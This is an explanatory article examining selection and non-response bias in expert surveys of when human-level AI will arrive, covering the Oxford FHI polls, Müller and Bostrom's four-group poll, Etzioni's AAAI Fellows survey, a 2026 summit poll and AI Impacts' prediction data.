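# Selection bias in early surveys of when human-level AI will arrive

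## What did the two Oxford surveys ask, and whom?

Two of the best-known early surveys of when machines will match humans in intellectual ability came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term future and risks to humanity. In January 2011, FHI polled people at one of its own conferences. Between November 2012 and May 2013, its researchers polled four more groups, two of which were conference audiences. The median respondent gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2050 in the first survey and by 2040 in the second.

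Critics objected that many respondents had gone to these conferences because they already expected human-level AI soon, and that this made the surveys' dates earlier. This kind of error is called selection bias, which occurs when the way people come to be in a sample is related to the answers they give. Whether the samples were biased is a separate question from whether the dates were wrong, since a biased sample can still guess right and even a survey that represents a whole field can forecast poorly.

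The objection concerns the artificial general intelligence (AGI) community. AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans do. Building it was the founding aim of AI research in the 1950s, but by about 2010 nearly everyone in the field was building systems for particular tasks. A small group wanted to return to the original goal and work on it directly. Ben Goertzel, who did much of the organising, told the group's history to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. The AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" when Goertzel needed a title for a book of papers. A workshop followed in 2006 and the first full conference in 2008. At the workshop, Goertzel realised that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of harming their reputations.

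The AGI community was small. Goertzel (2009), in *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence*, put attendance at the second conference at 100. According to Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the community's members held that existing approaches were in principle good enough to reach human-level intelligence in the foreseeable future. A poll of AGI researchers therefore partly samples people who joined because they thought the goal was within reach.

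Both Oxford polls asked each respondent for three years, by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Someone who answers 2025, 2050 and 2120 is very unsure when it will arrive, which a single best guess would hide. The pollsters then reported the median, or middle, answer for each of the three probabilities.

Both polls also called their target HLMI, which stood for "human-level machine intelligence" in 2011 and "high-level machine intelligence" in 2012–13. The definitions differed as well.

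### The 2011 conference poll

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held its Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford from 14 to 17 January 2011. According to the institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, the event mixed philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, and drew both experts and students. On 16 January the organisers gave participants a paper form. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports 35 completed forms and a response rate of about 41%, which implies that roughly 85 people could have answered.

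The form defined HLMI as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. A system that could do most office work but no original science would not meet this definition. Respondents were to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and they could answer "never".

The median 10% date was 2028, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2020 and 2030. The median 50% date was 2050, with the middle half between 2040 and 2080. The median 90% date was 2150, with the middle half between 2100 and 2250. Two people's answers implied that HLMI was impossible, and three more put the chance of its ever arriving between 50% and 90%. Even among those who gave dates, a quarter put the 50% date at 2080 or later, so the group did not uniformly expect HLMI soon.

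Most of the respondents did not work in AI. Eight gave their field as AI or robotics, eight as computer science or engineering, and six as philosophy. The rest came from business or from other subjects, including neuroscience and literature. They shared an interest in the topic. On a five-point scale of how much they had thought about these issues before the conference, the average was 3.75, just short of "minor research focus". AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines, noted in *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* that the answers split roughly evenly over the top three levels.

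Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of "an already self-selected group" and recommended "a large grain of salt". They also pointed out that some participants had come as groups, presumably with similar views, so the 35 answers count for less than 35 independent opinions would. Sandberg, posting as Anders3 (2011), wrote in the blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular".

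They could compare it with an earlier survey about human-level AI, which Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel conducted among participants at the March 2009 AGI conference (AGI-09) and reported in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Of the 21 respondents, eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

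This survey asked about several milestones instead of one definition. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation, as 2020, 2040 and 2075. The median 50% date was 2030 for matching a third-grade pupil and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that their own respondents were somewhat more pessimistic than those at AGI-09, especially about the 90% date. The later dates are weak evidence of greater pessimism, because the two surveys used different milestones. The AGI-09 surveyors told participants who asked about the Turing test to think of an hour-long conversation, and passing that test is much easier than replacing humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, as the 2011 definition required. Nobel-quality science is a closer match, and its 50% date was 2045, compared with 2050 in the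 2011 survey. With samples of 21 and 35, that gap could easily be noise. The gap at 90% is harder to dismiss, since the median was 2100 for Nobel-quality science and 2150 for HLMI. Müller and Bostrom (2016) later noted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the two audiences also overlapped significantly.

An earlier survey, at a different sort of conference, had drawn much more sceptical answers. In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, an anniversary meeting for the field. Goertzel and colleagues described its participants as academic AI researchers mostly not focused on AGI. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. According to results that Müller and Bostrom obtained and published, 41% of the 123 respondents said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. "Every other aspect" is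 a stricter demand than either HLMI definition, so some of the difference comes from the wording. Still, few people at AI@50 seem to have shared the outlook of those at AGI-09.

### The poll of four groups in 2012–13

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers at FHI, wanted to improve on the small, specialised samples of earlier polls. They asked their questions between November 2012 and May 2013. They published a short version of the results, Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the full chapter in 2016. The paper they posted to the preprint server arXiv in August 2025 is the 2016 chapter, with the same data.

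Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They chose a newly coined term because phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps, and "human-level" tended to provoke resistance. The definition was in some ways less demanding than the 2011 one, because it required only typical human performance and covered most professions rather than virtually all cognitive tasks. But many professions involve physical work, which the 2011 definition left out.

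The word "most" was also ambiguous. One respondent pointed out in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that the target is easier to meet if "scientist" counts as one profession than if every scientific specialism counts separately. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have said whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do.

The short questionnaire first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make respondents think about what the goal involves before they put a date on it. It then asked for the three dates, assuming that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". Two further questions were about what would happen after HLMI arrived.

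The recruitment matters most for the charge of selection bias, and it differed a lot between the groups:

- **PT-AI** consisted of the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. They got the questionnaire more than a year later. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for attacking such claims, had been a keynote speaker.
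- **AGI** consisted of the 111 participants in two back-to-back conferences in Oxford in December 2012. One was the annual AGI conference, which FHI hosted, and the other was a meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI, which FHI organised. The pollsters announced the survey at the event and ran it about ten days later.
- **EETN** is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published AI researchers. In April 2013 the request went to the mailing list of its roughly 250 members.
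- **TOP100** consisted of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft Academic Search, a database of publications. The pollsters looked up their addresses and wrote to them in May 2013. These were older, senior people, many of them in the United States.

People seem to have been more likely to reply if they knew the pollsters. Those in the two conference groups, PT-AI and AGI, knew Müller and Bostrom or at least their events, while most people in EETN and TOP100 had probably never heard of them. The response rate was 65% for AGI, 49% for PT-AI, 29% for TOP100 and 10% for EETN. The AGI rate may be too high, because Müller elsewhere gave attendance at the main AGI meeting as about 150, and 72 replies from 150 people would be 48%.

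The table gives the median dates from Müller and Bostrom, each group's answers and the number of people invited.

| Group | Answers | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

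The last row gives the pooled medians, which are the medians of all the answers combined, so groups with more answers count for more. AGI supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and the pooled 50% date is the same as its own, while the other three groups' dates are eight to ten years later. The two conference groups together supplied 115 answers, about two thirds of the total. Some answers were counted more than once, because people who belonged to more than one group received the questionnaire once but their answer counted in each group.

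These dates also leave out everyone who ticked "never". At the 50% level, that was only 7 of 170 respondents. If all 170 answered the question, counting those seven as the latest answers moves the median by just three or four places in the ranking. At the 90% level, 28 people ticked "never", and counting them moves the median by 14 places, so 2075 is probably too early as a summary of what the whole sample thought. Doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive may also have been more common than the 50% figure suggests. In the question on research approaches, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet most of them apparently still gave a year for a 50% chance.

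The groups disagreed more about what would follow HLMI than about when it would arrive. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and to estimate the chance of superintelligence within 30 years, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 90% in the AGI group, 60% in PT-AI, 55% in EETN and 50% among the highly cited authors in TOP100. The AGI group's and TOP100's dates for HLMI had differed by two years at the 10% level, ten at the 50% level and five at the 90% level.

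The groups also disagreed about methods. In the AGI group, 46% thought that whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into a computer) might contribute most to HLMI, compared with nobody in TOP100.

Respondents from PT-AI, the sceptical philosophers' conference, were closer to the AGI group than to the other two groups in how dangerous they thought HLMI would be. The average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe, was 24% for AGI and 18% for PT-AI, against 8% for TOP100 and 6% for EETN. Müller and Bostrom described this as a split between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, although by their own account the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Another possible explanation is that only the AGI and PT-AI groups had attended conferences that the pollsters ran or hosted, and existential risk was a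 large part of FHI's work.

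## Why might these samples have produced early dates?

People who expect HLMI soon can become overrepresented at each of four steps in producing a survey's published median. First, some researchers choose to work on AGI, though most do not. Second, only some people attend the conferences where pollsters recruit. Third, only some of those who receive a questionnaire fill it in. Fourth, the pollsters combine the answers from different groups. A modest bias at each step can add up to a large one, even if every respondent reasons well.

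### From the field to the pooled median

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that experts may lean towards early dates because of who enters the field. A person's view of when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism or their understanding of the history of technology. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and AI researchers who think human-level intelligence is close are more likely to go into AGI. AGI researchers would then give early dates even if they knew nothing that their colleagues didn't. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement rather than on an explicit procedure that others can check, but most forecasts of human-level AI are of this kind.

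These samples may also have produced early dates because the respondents knew more about the field. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 post for an online reading group, raises the possibility that AGI research really is promising and that the people closest to it notice this first. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly describes the heads of AI companies as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI", but also as "among the most right about recent progress".

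Other AI researchers may have been biased toward late dates. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) quotes the veteran AI researcher Nils Nilsson complaining that concern for "respectability" had made his colleagues avoid the field's original ambition. If that caution also made their forecasts too late, it explains part of the roughly two-decade gap that AI Impacts estimates between AGI researchers and everyone else.

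Surveying conference attendees also tends to select for people who expect early dates. AI Impacts noted that the people at the AGI-09 conference were experts, but "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. Such audiences also include people who do no AGI research but are, in AI Impacts' words, "enthusiastic or concerned" about it. Selecting for concern has much the same effect as selecting for enthusiasm, since someone who expects human-level machines in 2300 has little reason to attend a conference on their dangers. A conference can also attract doubters, as PT-AI did.

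A survey has non-response bias when the people who answer it differ from those who don't. Someone who thinks the whole idea of HLMI is confused, for example, may see no point in putting a year on it.

AI Impacts pointed out that the gathering of optimists in one group would not bias the pooled results if pollsters sampled AGI researchers and other AI researchers in proportion to their numbers. In practice, pollsters have sampled AGI researchers far more heavily. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

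Selection effects can compound quickly. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally informed researchers, half of whom expect HLMI by 2040 and half after 2060. A conference on the subject attracts 15% of the first group and 5% of the second. A pollster then writes to everyone who attended, and 60% of attendees from the first group answer, compared with 40% from the second.

| Invented example | Expect HLMI by 2040 | Expect HLMI after 2060 | Early share |
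|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Attend the conference | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Answer the questionnaire | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Half of the field holds the early view, but 82% of the sample does, even though nobody has reasoned badly or knows more than anyone else. The odds that a researcher holds the early view are 1 to 1 in the field. Those who hold it are three times as likely to attend, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, and one and a half times as likely to answer, which raises them to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

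The pollster in this example would have a response rate of 55%, which looks respectable. Even a perfect response rate would only have lowered the early share to 75%, because most of the skew came from who attended. If the pollster also collected 20 answers from a random draw of the field, ten from each camp, the pooled early share would still be 73%.

These percentages are made up, and nobody knows the real ones for the Oxford conferences. Luke Muehlhauser, who had interviewed Goertzel about the AGI community, suspected that sampling bias made such surveys of little use. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* disagreed, arguing that the bias was probably no more than a few decades and that its direction was known. On that view, the surveys still give an upper limit, so if experts put the chance of AGI by 2022 at 10%, the true chance is probably no higher. This inference is reasonable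 for a sample of AGI researchers, but less safe for a mixed sample that includes the sceptics of PT-AI and mainstream researchers worried about their respectability.

### Walsh's objection

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, applied this reasoning to Müller and Bostrom's poll. He counted only 29 of the 170 respondents, those from TOP100, as leading experts. The largest group was the 72 people from the AGI conferences, who "might be expected to be predisposed to the early arrival of HLMI". This group also had the highest response rate, 64% compared with 31% overall, and typically gave earlier dates than the others.

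The numbers mostly support him. Few people on the Greek mailing list replied, which lowers the overall response rate. A fairer comparison is with PT-AI and TOP100, which together had a response rate of 38%, still far below the AGI group's. The AGI group gave the earliest median dates at the 50% and 90% levels, but at the 10% level the Greek researchers' median was two years earlier. If "expert" means a published AI researcher, the 26 Greek respondents also count, which brings the number of experts to 55 of 170, still under a third.

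The high response rate among AGI attendees makes the AGI median a better guide to what that audience thought, but it also gives them more weight in the pooled results. If they had answered at the 38% rate of PT-AI and TOP100, they would have supplied about 43 answers instead of 72, and their share of the total would have fallen from 42% to about 30%.

Walsh's objection counts most against the pooled 50% date of 2040. It has little force against the TOP100 group's own date of 2050, because AGI enthusiasts could affect that date only if they were also among the most-cited authors in AI. Walsh conjectured that researchers outside AGI would be more cautious, and AI and robotics experts did give later dates in the larger survey he ran to test this.

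### The people who did not answer

The TOP100 date has a separate weakness because 71 of the 100 authors did not reply. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a muddled idea would ignore the questionnaire. Their invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

Hubert Dreyfus, the PT-AI keynote speaker, declined to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, in a reply that Müller and Bostrom published with his permission. He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even drawing up the questions was a waste of time. His strong scepticism kept his answer out of the data, though one refusal doesn't show how many others declined for the same reason.

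To check whether non-response had biased their results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and sent them personal emails urging them to respond. They left out the AGI group because it "appears already biased in the opposite direction", and the Greek group because they could not tell which of its members had answered. Three people then responded, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

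Müller and Bostrom then compared these late replies with the earlier answers. The two TOP100 respondents expected HLMI sooner than their group did, by 25 years at the 50% level when compared with the group's median. The one PT-AI respondent gave a date earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but added that so small a sample "forbids confident judgment".

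The PT-AI reply fits that conclusion less well when it is compared with the survey's median instead of its mean. A few respondents who name very distant years can make the mean much later, which is why the survey's headline figures are medians. PT-AI's median 50% date was 2048 and its mean was 2092. The late reply's 50% date is 2083 if calculated from the published difference with the mean, and 2103 if calculated from the difference with the median, so one of the two figures must be slightly off. Either way, this person expected HLMI at least 35 years later than the median PT-AI respondent. Compared with the medians, the check produced two early replies and one late one.

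Three replies could hardly have settled the matter, whatever they contained. If two thirds of the silent TOP100 authors expected HLMI later than their group's median, two replies drawn at random from them would still both be early one time in nine. The replies were not really a random draw, either. The other 25 people had not answered an invitation, the reminders or a personal plea, and anyone who felt as Dreyfus did would probably be among them.

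The 29 answers from the TOP100 group limit how much the 71 missing answers could matter. The median answer was 2050, so about 15 respondents gave a 50% date of 2050 or earlier. The share of the whole group expecting HLMI by 2050 would be 15% if all 71 nonrespondents expected it later, and 86% if they all expected it by then. The data alone do not narrow this range.

Nobody believes either extreme, and milder assumptions narrow the range considerably. If between 30% and 70% of the authors who didn't reply expected HLMI by 2050, the share for the whole group would be between 36% and 65%. But three replies are weak evidence for that assumption.

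The same calculation for the Greek group, where 26 of about 250 replied, gives a range of 5% to 95% for the share who expected HLMI by the group's median date. For the AGI group, the range is 32% to 68%. Non-response therefore creates the least uncertainty about the AGI group, whose views are the least representative of the field as a whole.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Another way to avoid the problem is to survey people with no special tie to AGI. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. According to Walsh, the aim was to test whether researchers outside AGI would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

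According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows in March 2016, and 80 (41%) answered. Etzioni's question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next ten years. Six Fellows (7.5%) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) answered "never".

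Walsh names Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among those who responded, so the poll certainly reached prominent people.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, as an argument against Bostrom's warnings about AI. He complained that Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level intelligence would arrive was surveys of AI researchers, and he responded with his own survey. He added the last two categories together and, according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, concluded that 92% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. One Fellow commented: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

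The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. They argued that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with the ones Bostrom used. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a date more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level machines, so one would expect such people to choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, which is harder to achieve. Dafoe and Russell also objected to treating 25 years as the limit of what anyone can foresee. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

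They also pointed out that Bostrom did not rely on early dates. He had written that the survey's medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". Half of the respondents who gave a year thought there was a 90% chance of HLMI by 2075 or earlier, which left at most a 10% chance that it would take longer. Bostrom thought even a 10% chance of HLMI not arriving by 2100 was too low. He warned that the samples were small and "not necessarily representative of the general expert population", and he listed selection biases among the reasons not to read much into the surveys. He concluded from them only that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of coming much sooner or much later.

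Dafoe and Russell are right that the two polls don't conflict, but Etzioni's broad answer options made a conflict unlikely. "More than 25 years" covered everything from 2042 on, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expected it in 2500 would have chosen the same answer. Walsh observed that the results look similar if Etzioni's question is treated as asking for a 90% date, but he thought the question too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions. In Etzioni's poll, 25% said "never", compared with 16.5% at the 90% level in Müller and Bostrom's. However, the Fellows were ruling out superintelligence, while Müller and Bostrom's respondents were ruling out a machine that could do most human jobs.

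Nonresponse also limits Etzioni's poll. Only six of the 193 Fellows said they expected superintelligence within 25 years, but 113 did not answer, so the share among all Fellows could be anywhere from 3% to 62%. Müller and Bostrom had kept their wording neutral, but Etzioni named Bostrom and his book in the question, which may have encouraged people with strong feelings about either to reply. The Fellows' answers are reasonable evidence that few senior researchers expected superintelligence very soon, but they do not show whether Müller and Bostrom's 50% date for HLMI was too early, or by how much.

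The exchange ended fairly amicably. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and said that time would tell about the rest.

### The same objection in 2026

Surveys of people who gather to discuss advanced AI still face this criticism. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential-risk work, polled attendees before the event. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date respondents gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

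The organisers cautioned that their respondents were a self-selected group, but they were discussing estimates of catastrophic risk. A commenter called titotal extended the point to the dates. People who think AGI is very far away are less likely to find AI safety pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in it. Those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. Critics saw the same selection in who entered the field and who attended the AGI conferences, although the respondents here were drawn more from people worried about AGI than from people trying to build it.

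Another commenter, Jan, noted that the organisers had chosen whom to invite, partly for sharing a certain set of ideas, a filter the Oxford polls largely lacked. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that attendees had received memos arguing for some of the positions the survey then asked about. One of the organisers accepted that the group leaned towards a particular outlook, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk, but thought many had probably answered before they read the memos. A third commenter named five schools of thought that Jan's description left out, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

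The narrow range of answers may also reflect selection. Half of the 50% dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a year after 2045. In 2013, about half of the highly cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050 or later. Thirteen years of progress would have brought most people's dates forward, so selection cannot fully explain the difference. But it would be unusual for nobody in a field to expect a date after 2045, and the people most likely to give one had little reason to be at the summit.

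## How large was the gap between AGI researchers and others?

Müller and Bostrom's poll allows the most direct comparison, because people at AGI conferences and other AI researchers answered the same questions within about six months of each other. The AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited (111 of 549) but 42% of those who answered (72 of 170).

### The four-group poll without the AGI attendees

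Without the AGI attendees, the median 50% date in Müller and Bostrom's survey would have been between 2048 and 2050, eight to ten years later than the published 2040. This range follows from the medians they published for the other three groups, which were 2048 for PT-AI and 2050 for both EETN and TOP100. The median of those groups' 98 answers combined can't be earlier than the earliest group median, because at least half of the answers in every group fall on or after that year. By the same reasoning, it can't be later than the latest group median.

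| Chance of HLMI | All four groups | Without the AGI group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2020 to 2024 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2048 to 2050 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2075 to 2093 |

The last range starts at 2075, even though TOP100's 90% date was 2070, because removing a group that tends to give earlier dates can't make the median earlier. The AGI group shifted the 10% date by at most two years.

These ranges leave out people who ticked "never". If all seven people who ticked it at the 50% level belonged to the other three groups, counting them would make those groups' date somewhat later. Some people also belonged to more than one group, so removing the AGI group's answers doesn't remove everyone who attended an AGI conference. Both problems suggest that a gap of eight to ten years is, if anything, slightly too small.

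The gap appears only when comparing medians. The AGI group's mean 50% date was 2073, and the TOP100 group's was 2072. The AGI group evidently included some people who expected HLMI to take a very long time, which raised its mean.

### An error that hides the gap

The AGI group's 50% date was ten years earlier than TOP100's, but anyone relying on AI Impacts' summaries would have seen no difference. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists TOP100's dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the pooled figures for all four groups. The original survey paper gives TOP100's dates as 2024, 2050 and 2070.

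Someone probably copied the wrong row. In AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the TOP100 row is directly above the combined row and has the same three dates. The wrong figures go back at least to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* in September 2014, and they were still in AI Impacts' main table after an update in January 2024.

The error matters because it makes the most-cited authors in AI appear to agree exactly with AGI attendees on the 50% date, which would be good evidence against selection bias. It also affects the group best suited to testing for that bias. Muehlhauser, who gave the correct figures in a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, thought TOP100 was the only survey of human-level AI whose respondents were mostly AI scientists, weren't mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, and had been chosen by an objective criterion.

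Even with the corrected figure, the surveys do not disagree wildly. In *A summary of AI surveys* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts observed that almost all the surveys that asked for probabilities had a 50% date between 2040 and 2050. She took this mostly as a sign that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. TOP100's corrected date is still within that range, but at the late end instead of the early end.

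### Public predictions since 2000

AI Impacts also compared the groups using predictions people had made publicly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, had commissioned a collection of these, and AI Impacts corrected and extended it in 2015.

The predictions came in many forms, so AI Impacts (2015) converted each one into the earliest year by which the person's statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. "About 2045" became 2045. A statement that AI would obviously exist before the year 3000 was recorded as 3000, although the person probably expected it much sooner. The recorded years are therefore upper limits on when people thought human-level AI would become more likely than not.

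AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, called this "a quick and imprecise procedure". Her colleague Paul Christiano did the sorting, mostly from his knowledge of the fields and the people, plus some Googling. He didn't think he had looked at the predicted dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. If knowing that someone had given an early date made him more likely to class them as an AGI researcher, the sorting would have created part of the gap.

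| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers are 18 years apart. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap grows from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to at least about sixty between the least optimistic. Some of the other AI researchers predicted very late dates and had no real counterparts among the AGI researchers.

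Grace reported that about 85% of the AGI researchers (which would be 11 of 13) gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If the two groups held the same views, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of a gap, but the samples are too small to measure it precisely.

The figures for the other two groups are even less reliable. AI Impacts gives the median for "others" as 2101 in one table and uses 2062 in another. In a group of six, adding or reclassifying one person can move the median by decades.

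The gap may also partly reflect timing, since people made these predictions over at least 12 years and AI Impacts didn't check whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier. People in the dataset tended to put human-level AI about the same number of years away whenever they made their predictions, so a group that made its predictions ten years earlier would give dates about ten years earlier without being more optimistic.

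This probably explains little of the gap, because most of the predictions seem to come from a single series of interviews, which Alexander Kruel began in 2011 and probably finished in 2012. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 27 of his interviewees in the dataset, including 10 AGI researchers and 13 other AI researchers. Those 23 would be most of the 29 people in the main comparison. Kruel asked them all much the same question, about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The AGI researchers' median was 2031, and the other AI researchers' was 2062. So among people who answered much the same question at around the same time, the gap was 31 years, wider than in the whole dataset.

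However, the comparison depends heavily on whom Kruel chose to interview and who agreed. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts he looked at came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and Kruel's interviewees.

Public predictions are also biased because people who expect AI soon have more reason to speak up. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original dataset recorded a prediction for Ray Kurzweil, who bet that one would, but nothing for his opponent, Mitch Kapor. AI Impacts tried to remove such errors, and estimated that public statements still gave median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys did. This bias would make both groups' dates too early, but it would change the gap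 between them only if it affected one group more.

### From a gap to an estimate of bias

AI Impacts estimated that forecasts differed by roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and by several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It concluded that selection made experts' forecasts too early by "decades", but probably by no more than these gaps.

The gap is an upper limit on the effect of selection if the other influences on AGI researchers' dates mostly make them earlier too. Wishful thinking could do this, as could people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take.

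Expertise is the weak point in this argument because, as AI Impacts acknowledged, it could shift predictions in either direction. Working on AGI might teach people that the problem is harder than it looks, leading them to predict later dates. This would hide some of the effect of selection, so the bias could be larger than the gap between AGI researchers and others.

Some of the gap should also come from researchers outside AGI, who will be a little too pessimistic as a group if optimists leave for AGI. AI Impacts thought this effect was small because the remaining group is so much larger. For example, if 5% of AI researchers work on AGI and their average predicted date is 20 years earlier than everyone else's, then their average is 19 years earlier than the whole field's, while the other researchers' average is only one year later than the field's.

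AGI researchers' own forecasts were plausibly decades earlier than those of the rest of the field, but an error of decades in a mixed sample is less convincing. The median of all predictions since 2000 was 2042, only nine years before the AI researchers' 2051, even though AGI researchers and futurists made nearly half of the predictions. (The six late predictions from "others" offset some of their influence.) The AGI attendees shifted Müller and Bostrom's 50% date by about the same amount. An error of several decades would require AI researchers in general to be biased too, and the main evidence for the size of that bias is a comparison with six people.

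### Bias, expertise or over-optimism?

All of this assumes that the gap reflects bias. Grace considered selection alongside two other explanations: AGI researchers might know more, or they might be too optimistic about their own project, as people usually are. She found it hard to imagine that selection played no part.

The explanation for the gap affects how much weight AGI researchers' forecasts deserve. They deserve more weight than other people's if the researchers know more, but less weight, or at least some correction, if the researchers are over-optimistic or selected for optimism.

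Grace hoped the spread of the predictions might help settle this. Over-optimism about one's own project might shrink every waiting time by the same proportion. If other AI researchers expected to wait 10, 40 or 120 years, and AGI researchers expected half as long in each case, the gaps would be 5, 20 and 60 years. This is very close to the pattern in the data.

Selection predicts much the same pattern. If only the more optimistic half of AI researchers went into AGI, the two groups' earliest dates would be similar, but the AGI group would have none of the late ones. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* had remarked that the AGI predictions looked like the most optimistic half of the AI predictions. Expertise could also explain the missing late dates, if well-informed people could rule them out. Grace concluded that all three explanations roughly fit the data and that she couldn't infer much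 from the shapes of the curves.

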